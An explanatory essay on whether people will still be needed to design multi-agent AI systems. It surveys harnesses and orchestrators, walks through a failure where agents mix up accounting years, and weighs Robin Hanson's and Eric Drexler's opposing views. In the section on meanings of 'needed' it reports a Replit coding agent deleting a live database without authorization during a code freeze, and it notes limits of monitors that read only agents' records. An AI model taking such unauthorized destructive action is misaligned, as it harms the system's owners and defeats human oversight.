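# Will People Still Be Needed to Design Multi-Agent AI Systems?

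## What designing a multi-agent system involves, and what "needed" can mean

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that share a task and pass work or information to one another. Companies use these systems to search the web, write software and run research projects. Designing one involves dividing the work, deciding how the programs communicate, and making their results fit together. People used to do nearly all of this design work. AI now does some of it, and researchers disagree about whether people will still be needed for the rest.

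### The parts

The basic unit of a multi-agent system is the agent, an AI model run in a loop. It takes an action, such as a web search, receives the result, and continues toward a goal. If a user wants a report on a company, a lead agent might assign one agent to research the company's finances, another its lawsuits and a third its products, then write a single report from their findings. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from mid-2025 by the developer of the Claude models, describes a commercial product organized this way.

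The three researchers may well be copies of one model with different instructions. In *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a system for developing economic theory, agents can share a model but have different roles and permissions. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, also requires an agent to keep a private memory from one turn to the next. A checker that reads the draft report once and remembers nothing would therefore be a tool rather than a fifth agent.

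Each model has a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that determine what input the model receives and what it can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) gives a stricter definition with four requirements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that can change something outside the model; active selection of the model's input; and at least one control that works regardless of what the model does, such as a cap on the number of tool calls. Designers usually use an existing model without changing it, so much of what they design is the harness.

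The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Here that is the lead agent. (De Macedo keeps the word for a fixed pipeline that always runs the same steps. The wider sense is the useful one here, because a lead agent can change its plan halfway.)

### Seven decisions

Whoever builds the company-research system must decide what the system is for, how to divide the task, what information each agent sees, how agents pass on their results, what to do when results conflict, how to measure success, and who repairs the system when conditions change.

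Purpose comes first because the other answers depend on it. For example, a bank considering a loan cares about debts and pending claims, while a rival manufacturer cares about the product line. Akhbari describes a multi-agent system by eight components (agents, available operations, communication, permissions, shared state, control, starting conditions and an evaluator). Purpose belongs to a separate description of the problem, along with the "true quality" of a solution, which nobody can compute in practice.

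Anthropic's engineers found that dividing a task among agents takes care, though it looks simple in this case because finances, lawsuits and products are separate subjects. Their lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions also launched 50 subagents for simple queries, so the engineers wrote rules for effort into the prompts: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, more than ten agents for complex research. People and AI thus already shared this decision in 2025, with the lead agent dividing each task within rules that people had written.

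The next decision is which agents can communicate with each other. In the simplest arrangement, the three researchers report only to the lead agent. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system with this restriction, which keeps coordination simple and leaves all the overall reasoning to the orchestrator. A star of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, while a network that joins every pair has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For the four agents here, that means 3 links versus 6, and for twenty agents it means 19 versus 190. According to *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), tasks in which every agent must agree need a complete or nearly complete network, and more rounds of interaction do not make up for a bad pattern of links.

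Agents can pass results to each other as free text, as a table with fixed fields, or through a shared workspace. *pAI-Econ-claude* uses a workspace and forbids direct messages between agents, so a person can inspect and edit one agent's output before the next one starts. Small mistakes in these handoffs can cause failures. In one case from *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent handed over to another, but the second agent received no task because the program added the user's message to the chat history too late.

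Agents' reports can also conflict. For example, the finance agent may report that the company has sold a division whose products the product agent still lists as current. The lead agent can pick one account, send both agents back to check, or pass the disagreement to a person, as *pAI-Econ-claude* does. Letting agents argue until they agree is riskier. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones, mostly among small models that anyone can download. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35 percent, but agents held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60 percent of the failed debates and 8 percent of the successful ones. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. These agents were all answering the same question, whereas agents with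 divided work may not notice that they disagree.

Measuring success is difficult because builders will tune the system to score well on whatever measure they use. Anthropic had another language model judge the output on factual accuracy, accurate citations, completeness, quality of sources and sensible use of tools. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred content farms, pages written to rank well in search engines, to academic PDFs and personal blogs. The automated scores had missed this. Akhbari calls the difference between a score and the real worth of the output the proxy-quality gap.

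The last part of the work is repair, which is needed when, for example, a court database changes its login page, the company moves its year-end, or a new model responds differently to the old prompt. Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behavior unpredictably, and they shift traffic to new versions gradually to avoid breaking agents in the middle of a task. They also gave part of the repair work to AI. One agent tested faulty tools and rewrote their descriptions, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40 percent less time.

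### A failure that no single agent causes

Say the company's accounting year ends on June 30. The finance agent follows the company's accounts and reports revenue of $400 million for 2025, meaning the twelve months to June 2025. The lawsuit agent works from court records and reports $30 million in settlements for 2025, meaning January to December, with $6 million settled in March and $24 million in September. The lead agent divides one figure by the other and writes that settlements consumed 7.5 percent of revenue. If there were no other settlements, the correct figure for the accounting year is 1.5 percent. The reported percentage is five times too high, even though the finance and lawsuit agents reported accurately and the lead agent divided correctly.

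*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls the general type a parameter propagation problem, in which a setting that one component needs does not reach it correctly from another. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent frameworks in 2025 and found causes including conflicting assumptions and incomplete passing of context. *Dittany* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which every agent completes its assigned work but the combined output leaves part of the request unanswered.

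Checking the agents one at a time will not find the mistake, and a judge that compares the report with the agents' notes will not find it either, because the numbers match. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why in general terms. If two situations leave exactly the same record and only one of them is a failure, no monitor that reads only that record can judge both correctly, however many such monitors are added. "Revenue for 2025: $400 million" is the same text under either calendar. The missing information has to come from outside the record, here from the company's filings. A program that looks up the accounting year could supply it without a person, provided someone or something had included that lookup in the system.

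That forethought is part of integration, the work of making separately built parts function as one system that its owners can still change later. Modularity is a separate goal, which is to keep dependencies between parts few so that changing one part forces few changes elsewhere. The company-research system is very modular because the three researchers work independently, but that independence also allowed the mismatch. One fix is to have every agent read the same definition of the reporting period. This adds a dependency but makes the system easier to change, because when the company moves its year-end, somebody edits one line. In *A Tangled Task Future*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly observes that moving a repeated pattern in ordinary software into one shared piece of code makes the code both more connected and easier to change in useful ways.

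### Four meanings of "needed"

The claim that people are needed for this work may mean that AI lacks the skill to do it as well. Perhaps an experienced human designer would foresee the accounting-year problem and an AI designer would not. Experiments can test whether this is true, and the result can change with each new model.

"Needed" may instead mean that people are still worth employing to do the work, which depends on cost as well as skill. Designers can lose work they do better than AI if AI costs a hundredth as much. They can also keep work that AI does better if the task comes up only once a year, because automation has fixed costs and, as Hanson points out, those costs are easier to justify for tasks that people do often.

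A person may also be needed for their authority, however well the machine does the work. The law may require a person, or the people affected may consent only if one is involved. Li and colleagues cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, developers must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A bank that relies on the company report when it lends might have a similar duty.

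Finally, "needed" can mean that handing the work over to AI would be dangerous, even if AI did it well on average and the law allowed it. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database without authorization during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. An AI that designs other agents also sets their permissions, so its mistakes can have wider effects than those of an agent doing one task.

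*Humans in the Loop*, a legal paper by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), similarly distinguishes several roles for a person in an automated decision. These include correcting errors, providing resilience, justifying the decision, protecting dignity and bearing accountability. Roughly, correcting errors is a matter of skill, resilience is a matter of safety, and the other three concern authority. All of these are separate from whether the person is worth the salary.

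A person can lose one of these roles and keep another. A credit officer might sign off on the company report after an AI has designed the system and its agents have written every word. The officer still has authority but may no longer have the skill to judge the report. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI degrades the abilities that oversight requires. If so, the officer would still sign, but the signature would offer less protection. Adding a person also doesn't always improve the result. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. An organization may therefore have to keep a human reviewer for legal reasons on a task where the reviewer makes the output slightly worse.

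### People and human-like minds

"People" is also ambiguous. It usually means biological humans, but one of the main arguments in this debate defends a larger class, human-like minds, which includes software that inherits the structure of the human brain. The clearest case is a brain emulation, a hypothetical copy of a particular person's brain running on computer hardware. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson separates the brain's software from its hardware and asks how the software would compete if it could run on the same machines as other software. Hanson is pessimistic about the hardware, because machines seem bound to do everything better and more cheaply in the end if human minds stay inside biological brains while computers keep improving. A future in which emulations design every multi-agent system would support Hanson's case for human-like minds, but it would also leave every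 biological designer out of work. Nobody has built such an emulation, so the argument offers living designers little reassurance about their jobs.

### Four positions and the questions between them

Hanson thinks human-like minds may keep the work of integration, because they combine many mental tools better than the software people have written so far. Others expect AI to take over integration like any other task. They can cite automated design, in which an AI system proposes, tests and revises the design of other AI systems, as *ABSTRAL* (2026) does for teams of agents. A third view is that capable models will need little designed structure, since an orchestrator such as the one in *AOrchestra* (2026) can create the subagents it needs during the task. Li and colleagues argue that people will still be needed because someone must authorize the goals and standards of any system that serves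 human purposes, even when machines do the routine checking and execution.

Some of these positions are compatible. Li and colleagues could be right about goals even if AI does all the technical design, in which case people would keep authority but lose the skilled work. The positions differ on four factual questions.

- Does AI design multi-agent systems as well as human experts do? If it does, the claim that people are needed for their skill is in trouble already, and if simple arrangements do equally well, there is less design work for anyone.
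- Does software written by AI fit together badly and decay faster than software written by people? Hanson's argument predicts that it will, and a system can pass its tests on the first day while becoming steadily harder to change.
- What do people still decide in the most automated projects? They may only choose goals and approve results, or they may also be rescuing the architecture when it stops holding together.
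- Does competition keep or remove human designers? A firm may prefer to have people in charge of its systems and still lose customers to a firm that does without them.

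## The case that human-like minds will keep the work of integration

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who once did AI research at Lockheed and NASA, made this case in three posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *A Tangled Task Future* appeared in 2017, apparently before *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, which dates from late August of that year or soon after. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* followed on January 21, 2019. Hanson wrote all three before language models could run a multi-agent system, and some parts of his argument have held up better than others.

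Hanson cautiously concludes that human-like minds may keep a large share of the work for a long time. He thinks people who find this obviously impossible rarely explain why.

### Automation starts with the loosest tasks

*A Tangled Task Future* describes the economy as a network of tasks. Two tasks are connected if people must coordinate them, and the more detailed the coordination must be, the stronger the connection. Hanson calls a task tangled when it sits in a densely connected part of this network. A task with few direct links can still be tangled if its neighbors have many. Links to the outside world also count. A farmer who decides alone when to harvest may have a tangled task because the decision has to fit the weather, the soil and the state of the crop.

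In the company-research system, downloading the accounts is hardly tangled, because the program needs only a name and a year to return a file. Choosing the reporting period is much more tangled, because the revenue figure, the settlement total, the ratio between them and the bank's lending rules all depend on it.

Hanson compares automation to untangling a pile of cables, where it makes sense to start with the loosest cable in the loosest part of the pile. Before computers, people had to do even mental tasks that used a tiny fraction of their abilities, and these were automated first. Cheaper hardware then made it worthwhile to write software for harder tasks. Automating a task also means adjusting the tasks around it, so a task tied to many others can be expensive to automate even when a program can already do it.

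At any given time, then, people are left with the more tangled work. Hanson's examples include planning, judging quality, resolving conflicts, communicating and coordinating, which cover most of the decisions involved in designing a multi-agent system. His examples of less tangled work include monitoring, estimating, moving objects, operating machines and repairing equipment. Hanson adds that tangled tasks tend to pay more, especially in large organizations.

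Automation hasn't followed this list very closely. Language models interpret documents, give advice and draft plans, all of which Hanson counts as tangled, while people still do much of the work of handling and moving objects. Hanson could reply that each heading covers easy and hard cases. Explaining a contract to a stranger requires little coordination, but explaining it to a client during a negotiation requires a lot. That reply is fair, but it means we can't tell how tangled a task is from its name. "Designing a multi-agent system" could also cover both kinds of work.

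### Why a brain might be well integrated

Hanson thinks poor integration is tolerable in software that does a loosely connected task, because the software doesn't have to fit with much else. It becomes a serious handicap in the remaining, highly interconnected tasks, where brains are supposed to have their advantage. In AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as having many tools, none of them fully general. By this account, programmers can imitate the brain's tools one at a time, with varying success, and still not know how to combine them into a mind.

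*How Does Brain Code Differ?* proposes a cause. Hanson uses "code" for the structures in a brain as well as for computer programs, and compares how the two came about. Brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy. Evolution also never separated the brain's software from its hardware, so there was no separate memory that could store a new ability using little space or energy. That left three ways to add one: grow more tissue, lose an old ability, or find a more compact way to represent the abilities already there. Hanson argues that, over a very long time, the pressure to save space produced well-organized code full of shared abstractions.

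A programmer has the much easier option of opening a blank file. Programmers look for existing code they can adapt, and if they find none, they write something new, connect it to the old code where convenient, and try to keep the connections few. They put only limited effort into finding a better overall organization. Hanson concludes that human programmers produce highly modular but not very well organized code, while brains are better integrated and less modular.

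Suppose a program has ten routines of 100 lines each, and each has its own code for handling dates. A programmer with plenty of space who needs an eleventh routine writes another 100 lines, for a total of 1,100. A programmer with no space left has to look for what the ten have in common. If date handling takes up 60 lines of each, one shared date routine of 80 lines can replace all ten copies. That cuts the program to 480 lines (ignoring the few needed to call the shared routine), 400 of other code plus the 80, which leaves ample room for the eleventh routine. The program is less modular because all the routines depend on the shared code, but a change to the calendar now requires one edit instead of ten.

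Hanson uses the same contrast to explain software rot, in which programs become harder to change as people keep modifying them, until starting again is less work. What a person learns over a lifetime also rots a little, as people become less flexible with age. But Hanson sees little sign of rot in the much older brain systems that do the learning.

One problem with this explanation is that saving space doesn't always improve organization. The programmer with no space left might notice that the date routine does the same arithmetic as the invoice numbers, and use it for both. The program gets shorter, but the next change to the calendar breaks the invoices. One commenter on Overcoming Bias describes the brain as "a multi-million year experiment with spaghetti code", which many such shortcuts would produce. Hanson's explanation requires evolution to have found mostly good abstractions, but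 the main evidence offered is that human behavior is flexible.

Scarcity might lead to modularity instead. In a forum comment, Putera summarizes an argument by Thomas Griffiths that limited computation leads people to break problems into parts, and so to find modular solutions. Griffiths describes how a mind solves problems and Hanson describes how evolution built the mind, so both could be right. Still, a shortage of resources doesn't always lead to dense integration.

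The meaning of "rot" is also unclear. A different commenter on Overcoming Bias, a programmer, points out that a system can adapt well to new conditions even if its code is a mess that no outsider can safely edit. A chess program that can't learn Go is inflexible in use, but its code has rotted only if developers who want to adapt it to Go find rules about particular chess moves scattered through the search procedure. By that standard, the commenter says, brain code is "close to maximally rotten", because nobody can edit it, even though it learns superbly. A reply that appears to be Hanson's accepts that the two kinds of adaptability are distinct.

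This distinction matters for multi-agent systems because their owners need to be able to change them from outside. The brain is an excellent example of the first kind of adaptability but a terrible one of the second. To extend the argument from brains to the design of multi-agent systems, Hanson must also claim that a mind whose parts fit together well will build things whose parts fit together well.

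### From the mind to the code it writes

*A Tangled Task Future* supports that claim by observing that software written by an organization is less well integrated than software written by one person, and that its structure tends to mirror the way people in the organization communicate. Programmers call the second observation Conway's law, after Melvin Conway, who published it in 1968. This happens because the people who write two parts of a program that exchange data have to agree on a format. Teams that talk every day can keep adjusting and widening the connection between their parts, while teams that rarely talk will settle on a narrow one early and leave it alone.

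The same reasoning applies to teams of agents. In the company-research system, the finance agent and the lawsuit agent never communicate, and their report contains two figures calculated using different calendars. A single agent writing both parts might have noticed the mismatch.

Hanson argues that if a group of people writes less integrated software than a single brain does, then software, which is itself less integrated than a brain, should write software that is even less integrated. Evolution wrote the code in brains, so in the 2019 post Hanson calls the ordinary artificial code that brains write "code-squared", and code written by artificial code "code-cubed". Hanson predicts that code-cubed will be more modular than the artificial code people write, will be worse organized, and will rot faster.

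Hanson's first reason is that the machine writing the code is less well integrated than a brain, so it brings less coherence to what it writes. His second is that it writes much faster than a person and has plenty of empty memory, so it has even less reason to reorganize old code instead of adding new code. He therefore recommends having people write any code that must stay changeable for a long time, or whose author needs a broad understanding of the task and the systems around it.

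The prediction is useful because it can be tested. Hanson's account would be weaker if AI-written code turned out to be less modular than human code, better organized, or slower to decay.

Hanson's evidence in 2019 was weak. One example was the compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. When the original code changes, programmers rerun the compiler instead of editing its old output. A commenter added that programmers also regenerate code produced from a database's structure whenever that structure changes. In both cases, programmers maintain the original and treat the output as disposable, because they can replace it with almost no effort. But when an AI agent adds a feature to a company's billing system, its code becomes the original that somebody will have to maintain.

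Hanson's account of human programmers also gives reason to doubt that well-integrated minds reliably produce well-integrated code. He says that human code is not well organized and that it rots. He attributes this to the blank file, which is a condition of the work rather than a feature of the programmer's mind. An AI working under a strict size limit might then produce better-organized code than a person with no limit. Hanson says only that human mental integration "probably helps" people write integrated software, and the argument seems to support about that much.

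### Language, law and firms already fit human minds

The legacy argument allows that brains may be poorly designed. Companies keep old software running for decades because so many other systems depend on it, even when nobody would build it that way today. In *A Tangled Task Future*, Hanson suggests that human minds could survive for the same reason. He admits their defects: evolution shaped them for foraging, they communicate slowly, and they have no documentation or test suite. But people have spent thousands of years fitting tools, standards and institutions to them.

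*Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists language, firms, law and government as systems that human software already fits. Ordinary software has a similar advantage, because engineers have spent decades fitting it to computer hardware. Hanson imagines that descendants of human minds might talk in a much faster language derived from natural language and make agreements under a later form of contract law. Software that replaced human-like minds would have to work with these systems or replace them too.

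In July 2019, Hanson made a broader argument about old technologies in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Future*. Some new technologies replace old ones almost everywhere, as asphalt replaced gravel on busy roads. In other cases the old technology lasts a long time, and people still walk and build with wood. Hanson thinks old technologies last longer when both the uses and the competing technologies are varied, and mental work seems to fit that description. The technologies that replace old ones almost everywhere more often come from one or a few key innovations with something simple in common.

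This case depends heavily on whether AI progress comes in many small pieces or a few large ones. Hanson expected small pieces, but he said in the AI Impacts interview that examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view. Language models look like such an example. Developers use broadly the same method, training a large network on text and then refining it, to get a system that translates, writes programs and summarizes court records. Many smaller improvements in hardware, data and harnesses also contributed, so Hanson was partly right about how progress happens. But a single kind of system now competes with people across much of the mental work whose variety he expected to protect them.

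### Brains for the big picture

*How Does Brain Code Differ?* predicts that brains will manage the big picture and artificial code will manage the details. In both companies and computer programs, the higher levels deal with broad questions that change slowly, and the lower levels deal with narrow tasks that change quickly. Brains suit broad tasks that depend on many others. Artificial code suits narrow, modular tasks, and it takes few resources to run because it doesn't need a whole brain for a simple calculation. Hanson expects brains to keep some low-level tasks too, because those also depend on many others. Each kind of code also tends to persist where it is already common, because it coordinates more easily with its own kind.

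For a multi-agent system, Hanson's argument most simply suggests that human-like minds would set the overall architecture and software agents would do the searches. He also argues from stability. He expects artificial code to do well where problems change quickly, because the owner will need new code before rot matters. Much of a harness changes this quickly. Prompts and tool descriptions that suit one model may need rewriting for the next, so a design that decays in a year does little harm if its owner would have replaced it in six months. Human-like minds would be more likely to keep the work on parts that last, such as the system's purpose, the definitions its agents share and the formats that other organizations rely on.

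Hanson concedes in the 2019 post that the advantage may not be permanent, because fully artificial code may eventually become as well integrated as brain code. But he argues that brain emulations might arrive before then, and that the descendants of brain code could still be ahead because they would have been improving in the meantime. His case therefore depends heavily on whether emulations arrive first.

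### Emulations would replace living designers

In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares brain emulation to moving an old computer program to a new machine. One way is to watch what the program does, guess how it works, and write a new one that works the same way. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one so the original program can run unchanged. The emulator's author doesn't need to understand the program. To do this with a brain, engineers would need cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson thought all three would probably be good enough within roughly a century.

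An emulation could run on the same hardware as any other software, but that would not help biological workers. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, from *Our Future*, Hanson expects emulations to displace nearly all humans over a short period, because they would be close substitutes at a much lower cost. He also expects them to take back jobs that humans had recently lost to computers. A 2016 critique on the economics site Econlib faults Hanson's book *The Age of Em* for spending only about 2 percent of its length on the lives of biological humans, although the book says they will earn no wages.

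According to the same critique, the emulations would probably not be very human. Employers would choose the most robot-like people to copy, so emulations would differ only modestly from other advanced AI. Commenters on Hanson's posts suggest that firms would go further and edit the copies, for instance by removing a help-line worker's ability to take offense. In a reply on Overcoming Bias, someone who appears to be Hanson agrees that people would try to pare emulations down to the cheapest useful unit. After such changes, it might be hard to say whether the mind doing the job was still human-like.

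According to an Overcoming Bias post about the book, its premise is that emulations will arrive before anyone reaches human-level AI by the usual methods, even if emulations take many centuries. Hanson thought the usual methods would take centuries at past rates of progress. In July 2019 he gave the book an 80 percent chance of being a useful guide to the future, up from the "at least 5 percent" he had given in the book.

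Emulations now look unlikely to come first. Language models already write software and direct other agents, while nobody has emulated a human brain. If artificial systems become good at integration before emulations exist, the improved descendants of brain code that Hanson was counting on won't exist to compete with them. One commenter on Overcoming Bias made this objection at the time, arguing that engineered machines would fill most of the economy before anyone could upload a mind.

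The remaining argument for living designers is a shorter-term one. *A Tangled Task Future* says that until people learn to make software that integrates well, they may have to keep relying on human-like minds to design systems. For now, biological humans are the only human-like minds available. They keep the work as long as AI is worse at it, and Hanson's theory gives no estimate of how long that will be.

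### Where language models fit

Language models are artificial code by Hanson's labels. *Can Human-Like Software Win?* classes software that people "write (or train)" as artificial. When a reader of the 2019 post asked about neural networks, which underlie language models, a reply on Overcoming Bias that appears to be Hanson's described them as a small but growing part of artificial code. It added that experience so far had shown little about how they differ from other kinds. If the label is right, language models should be poorly integrated compared with brains.

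Hanson's explanation of why brains are well integrated suggests otherwise. Developers decide how many adjustable numbers a model will have, and training then has to fit grammar, law, arithmetic and programming into that one set of numbers. This is closer to evolution's situation than to that of a programmer, who can start a blank file for each new subject. The resulting model shares some of the features that Hanson attributes to brains, since it is densely connected and engineers can't easily break it into pieces that work alone. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can build a larger model far more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull, and training takes much less time. Even so, if limited space produces integration, language models should have some of it.

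*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* gives another reason to doubt that brains are special in this respect. It presents the brain as a general learning system, whereas an older view treats it as a set of evolved modules. If that is correct, people develop much of their mental integration through learning, and an artificial learner might too.

Language models aren't quite human-like software either, because they learn from human writing but don't inherit the brain's structure. In terms of Hanson's comparison with old programs, training a language model is closer to watching the program than to emulating it, except that the training procedure replaces the programmer's guesses.

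Language models, however, inherit much of the human mind's fit with human institutions. A language model can read a contract, follow a company's written procedures and explain a decision in English, because people wrote the text it learned from. This weakens the legacy argument considerably, because Hanson expected rivals of the human mind to struggle with systems built around human minds, and language models learned from the records of those systems. A model still can't own property or go to prison, but these limits concern authority more than skill at integration.

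Language models may fit best in a category that Hanson mentions but largely sets aside. *A Tangled Task Future* allows for software made by "some other process", neither descended from brains nor made in the familiar way. In the 2017 polls, only a quarter of Hanson's followers expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar software. The main reason they gave for expecting it to lose in the long run was that entirely new kinds of software would appear. Hanson answered that a new kind would start at a disadvantage, because less would have been invested in it and fewer systems would be designed to match it. Training on human text removed much of that disadvantage for language models, so the followers' guess looks better than Hanson's reply.

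The prediction about code-cubed holds up better against this objection than the rest of the argument does. A language model may be well integrated internally, but it writes programs into ordinary files with plenty of room. So even if Hanson's first reason fails, his second still applies: a fast writer with empty memory will add new code when it should reorganize the old. Rapid decay in AI-written code therefore wouldn't show that the AI lacks a human-like mind, because the cause could be the spare room in the files. In that case, a rule that made agents reorganize existing code before adding to it might fix much of the problem.

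In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, Hanson again says that software rots and that "in the end we usually just throw them away", referring to software systems. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, an account of the same interview, reports his view that very few systems last 40 or 50 years without a complete rebuild. The account does not distinguish human-written code from AI-written code. It predicts that entry-level programming tasks will disappear first, while experienced engineers direct AI agents and take charge of architecture, and that wages will rise, at least initially. This resembles the 2019 forecast, except that it has living engineers in place of emulations.

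Hanson has come to describe AI in more familial terms. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists an August 2023 interview titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers", and in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* he argues that people should think of AI as their descendants. In 2017 he concluded hopefully that "descendants of humans may have a long future as workers", but he meant descendants that inherited the structure of human brains. If AI also counts as a descendant, his conclusion could hold in an economy where no human or copy of a human designs anything.

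## The case that integration will be automated like any other task

Hanson allowed that artificial software might one day match the brain at integration. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI will take over integration just as it will any other task. He made the case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote it largely in response to researchers who expected advanced AI to be a single mind pursuing its own goals.

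Drexler proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, with no single system able to do everything. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that produces limited results for some task, using limited resources in a limited time. A system that translates contracts is a service, and so is a system that coordinates other services or develops new ones when the existing ones won't do. Those last two tasks are much of what the designer of a multi-agent system does.

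### Coordination as a specialty

In these terms, the company-research system has three research services and a lead agent that provides coordination. Drexler treats coordination as a specialty like the others. Engineers use different methods to design computer chips and aircraft structures, and he thinks the methods for building a system out of diverse subsystems differ from both. If so, integration is a technical field that AI can learn, much as it can learn chip design. He also thinks AI could automate both technical and managerial tasks in biomedical research.

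Drexler draws much of his evidence from companies. A chemical firm may need organic chemists, mechanical engineers, financial managers and people who deal with customers. It can train each group separately because their knowledge overlaps little. Drexler argues that a manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each group knows.

He and Hanson therefore disagree about the nature of work as well as about AI. A coordinator with a modest overview is enough if most tasks depend on each other in only a few ways, but it has to understand each task in detail if they depend on each other in hundreds of ways, as Hanson's tangled tasks do. The company report gives some support to both views. To avoid its mistake, the lead agent needed only one more fact about the accounts, the month in which the financial year ends. But it also needed to know that this fact mattered, out of the thousands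 in the company's filings.

To test how much tasks overlap, one reader of Shah's summary suggested connecting the inner layers of two neural networks that do different jobs, such as playing a Mario game and translating Greek, and seeing how heavily each comes to rely on the other.

Drexler also cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few small networks, chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they developed specialties in different features of grammar and meaning without being assigned them. This is good evidence that training can divide up work, but weaker evidence about integration, because the managing component and the small networks were trained together on one task. Services from different companies, such as an accounts service and a court-records service, have not been trained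 to work with each other.

### The argument from automated research

Drexler argues that AI will automate AI research, in three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks, bit by bit.

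The same reasoning applies to integration. Designing a multi-agent system is a human task wherever people still do it, so by the first premise AI will gradually take it over. Automated AI research speeds this up, because better research tools produce better AI for every other task, including further research.

Lermen, in a June 2026 preprint, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines. The version in Drexler's report doesn't require such a machine. Separate services can propose training methods, run tests and design chips, so AI improves even though no system rewrites itself.

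Drexler expected people to move over time from technical implementation to describing tasks and evaluating results, and he thought senior decision-makers would choose to keep their authority over strategy. That would leave people with only two of the designer's seven decisions: what the system is for and how to measure its success.

### Finding a service for a request

A large collection of services is useful only if requests reach the right ones. Drexler suggests representing each task and service as an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Training would place a service close to the tasks it does well. A program could then find services for a new request by looking for those nearby.

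Real embeddings have tens to thousands of dimensions, but this example uses three. The first number measures how much a task involves financial accounts, the second court records, and the third product information. A client asks what share of a company's revenue went to settlements over recalled products. This request involves accounts and court records equally, and product information half as much, so its embedding is (2, 2, 1).

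Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The request has length 3, the square root of 2² + 2² + 1², and each service below has length 1.

| Service | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
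|---|---|---|
| Accounts | (1, 0, 0) | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Court records | (0, 1, 0) | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Products | (0, 0, 1) | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

Suppose a service accepts a request only if the similarity is at least 0.9. None of the three services would then accept this request. As Shah explains, a service that creates services could respond by combining existing ones or by training a new one. If it combines them, a coordinator sends each part of the question to the relevant service and assembles the answer. If it trains a new one, a litigation-cost service appears at (2, 2, 1), and the same request will score 1 next time. The new service will also accept a similar request at (2, 1, 1), which scores about 0.95 with it but at most 0.82 with the original three.

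Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover parts of this space. A service-developing service is a very broad tile that takes a lot of time and resources to use the first time, because it has to gather data and train something. AI research systems, which look for new architectures and training methods, are a still slower backstop. The lookup itself is fast. He cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbors among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds. The online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

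### What the first premise assumes

Drexler's argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, that AI will automate every human task, which he introduces with the words "by hypothesis". Anyone who thinks AI will fail at integration already rejects that premise, so for them the argument assumes the point in dispute. Hanson could even accept the premise, since he expects only that human-like minds will keep the work for a long time, and the argument includes no dates.

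The conclusion also doesn't rule out a continuing role for people, since every task could be automated bit by bit and still leave some part to a person. AI could do 95 percent of the work on every integration project while people do the other 5 percent, which might include the most important decisions.

The best reply is to ask what makes integration an exception. Drexler breaks the development of a service into smaller jobs, such as interpreting requests, suggesting implementations, testing, monitoring and upgrading. Developers can automate these one at a time, so anyone who thinks human integrators will still be needed should be able to name a job that will be hard to automate. Hanson would name finding a better organization for the whole system. That is harder to automate piecemeal, because a designer who looks at one piece at a time won't see how the whole system is organized.

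There is also evidence that AI can do at least part of the work. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) describes Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. An agent helped assemble the tools and data sources, but Biomni's developers had specialist knowledge of their own, so the integration work was shared rather than fully automated.

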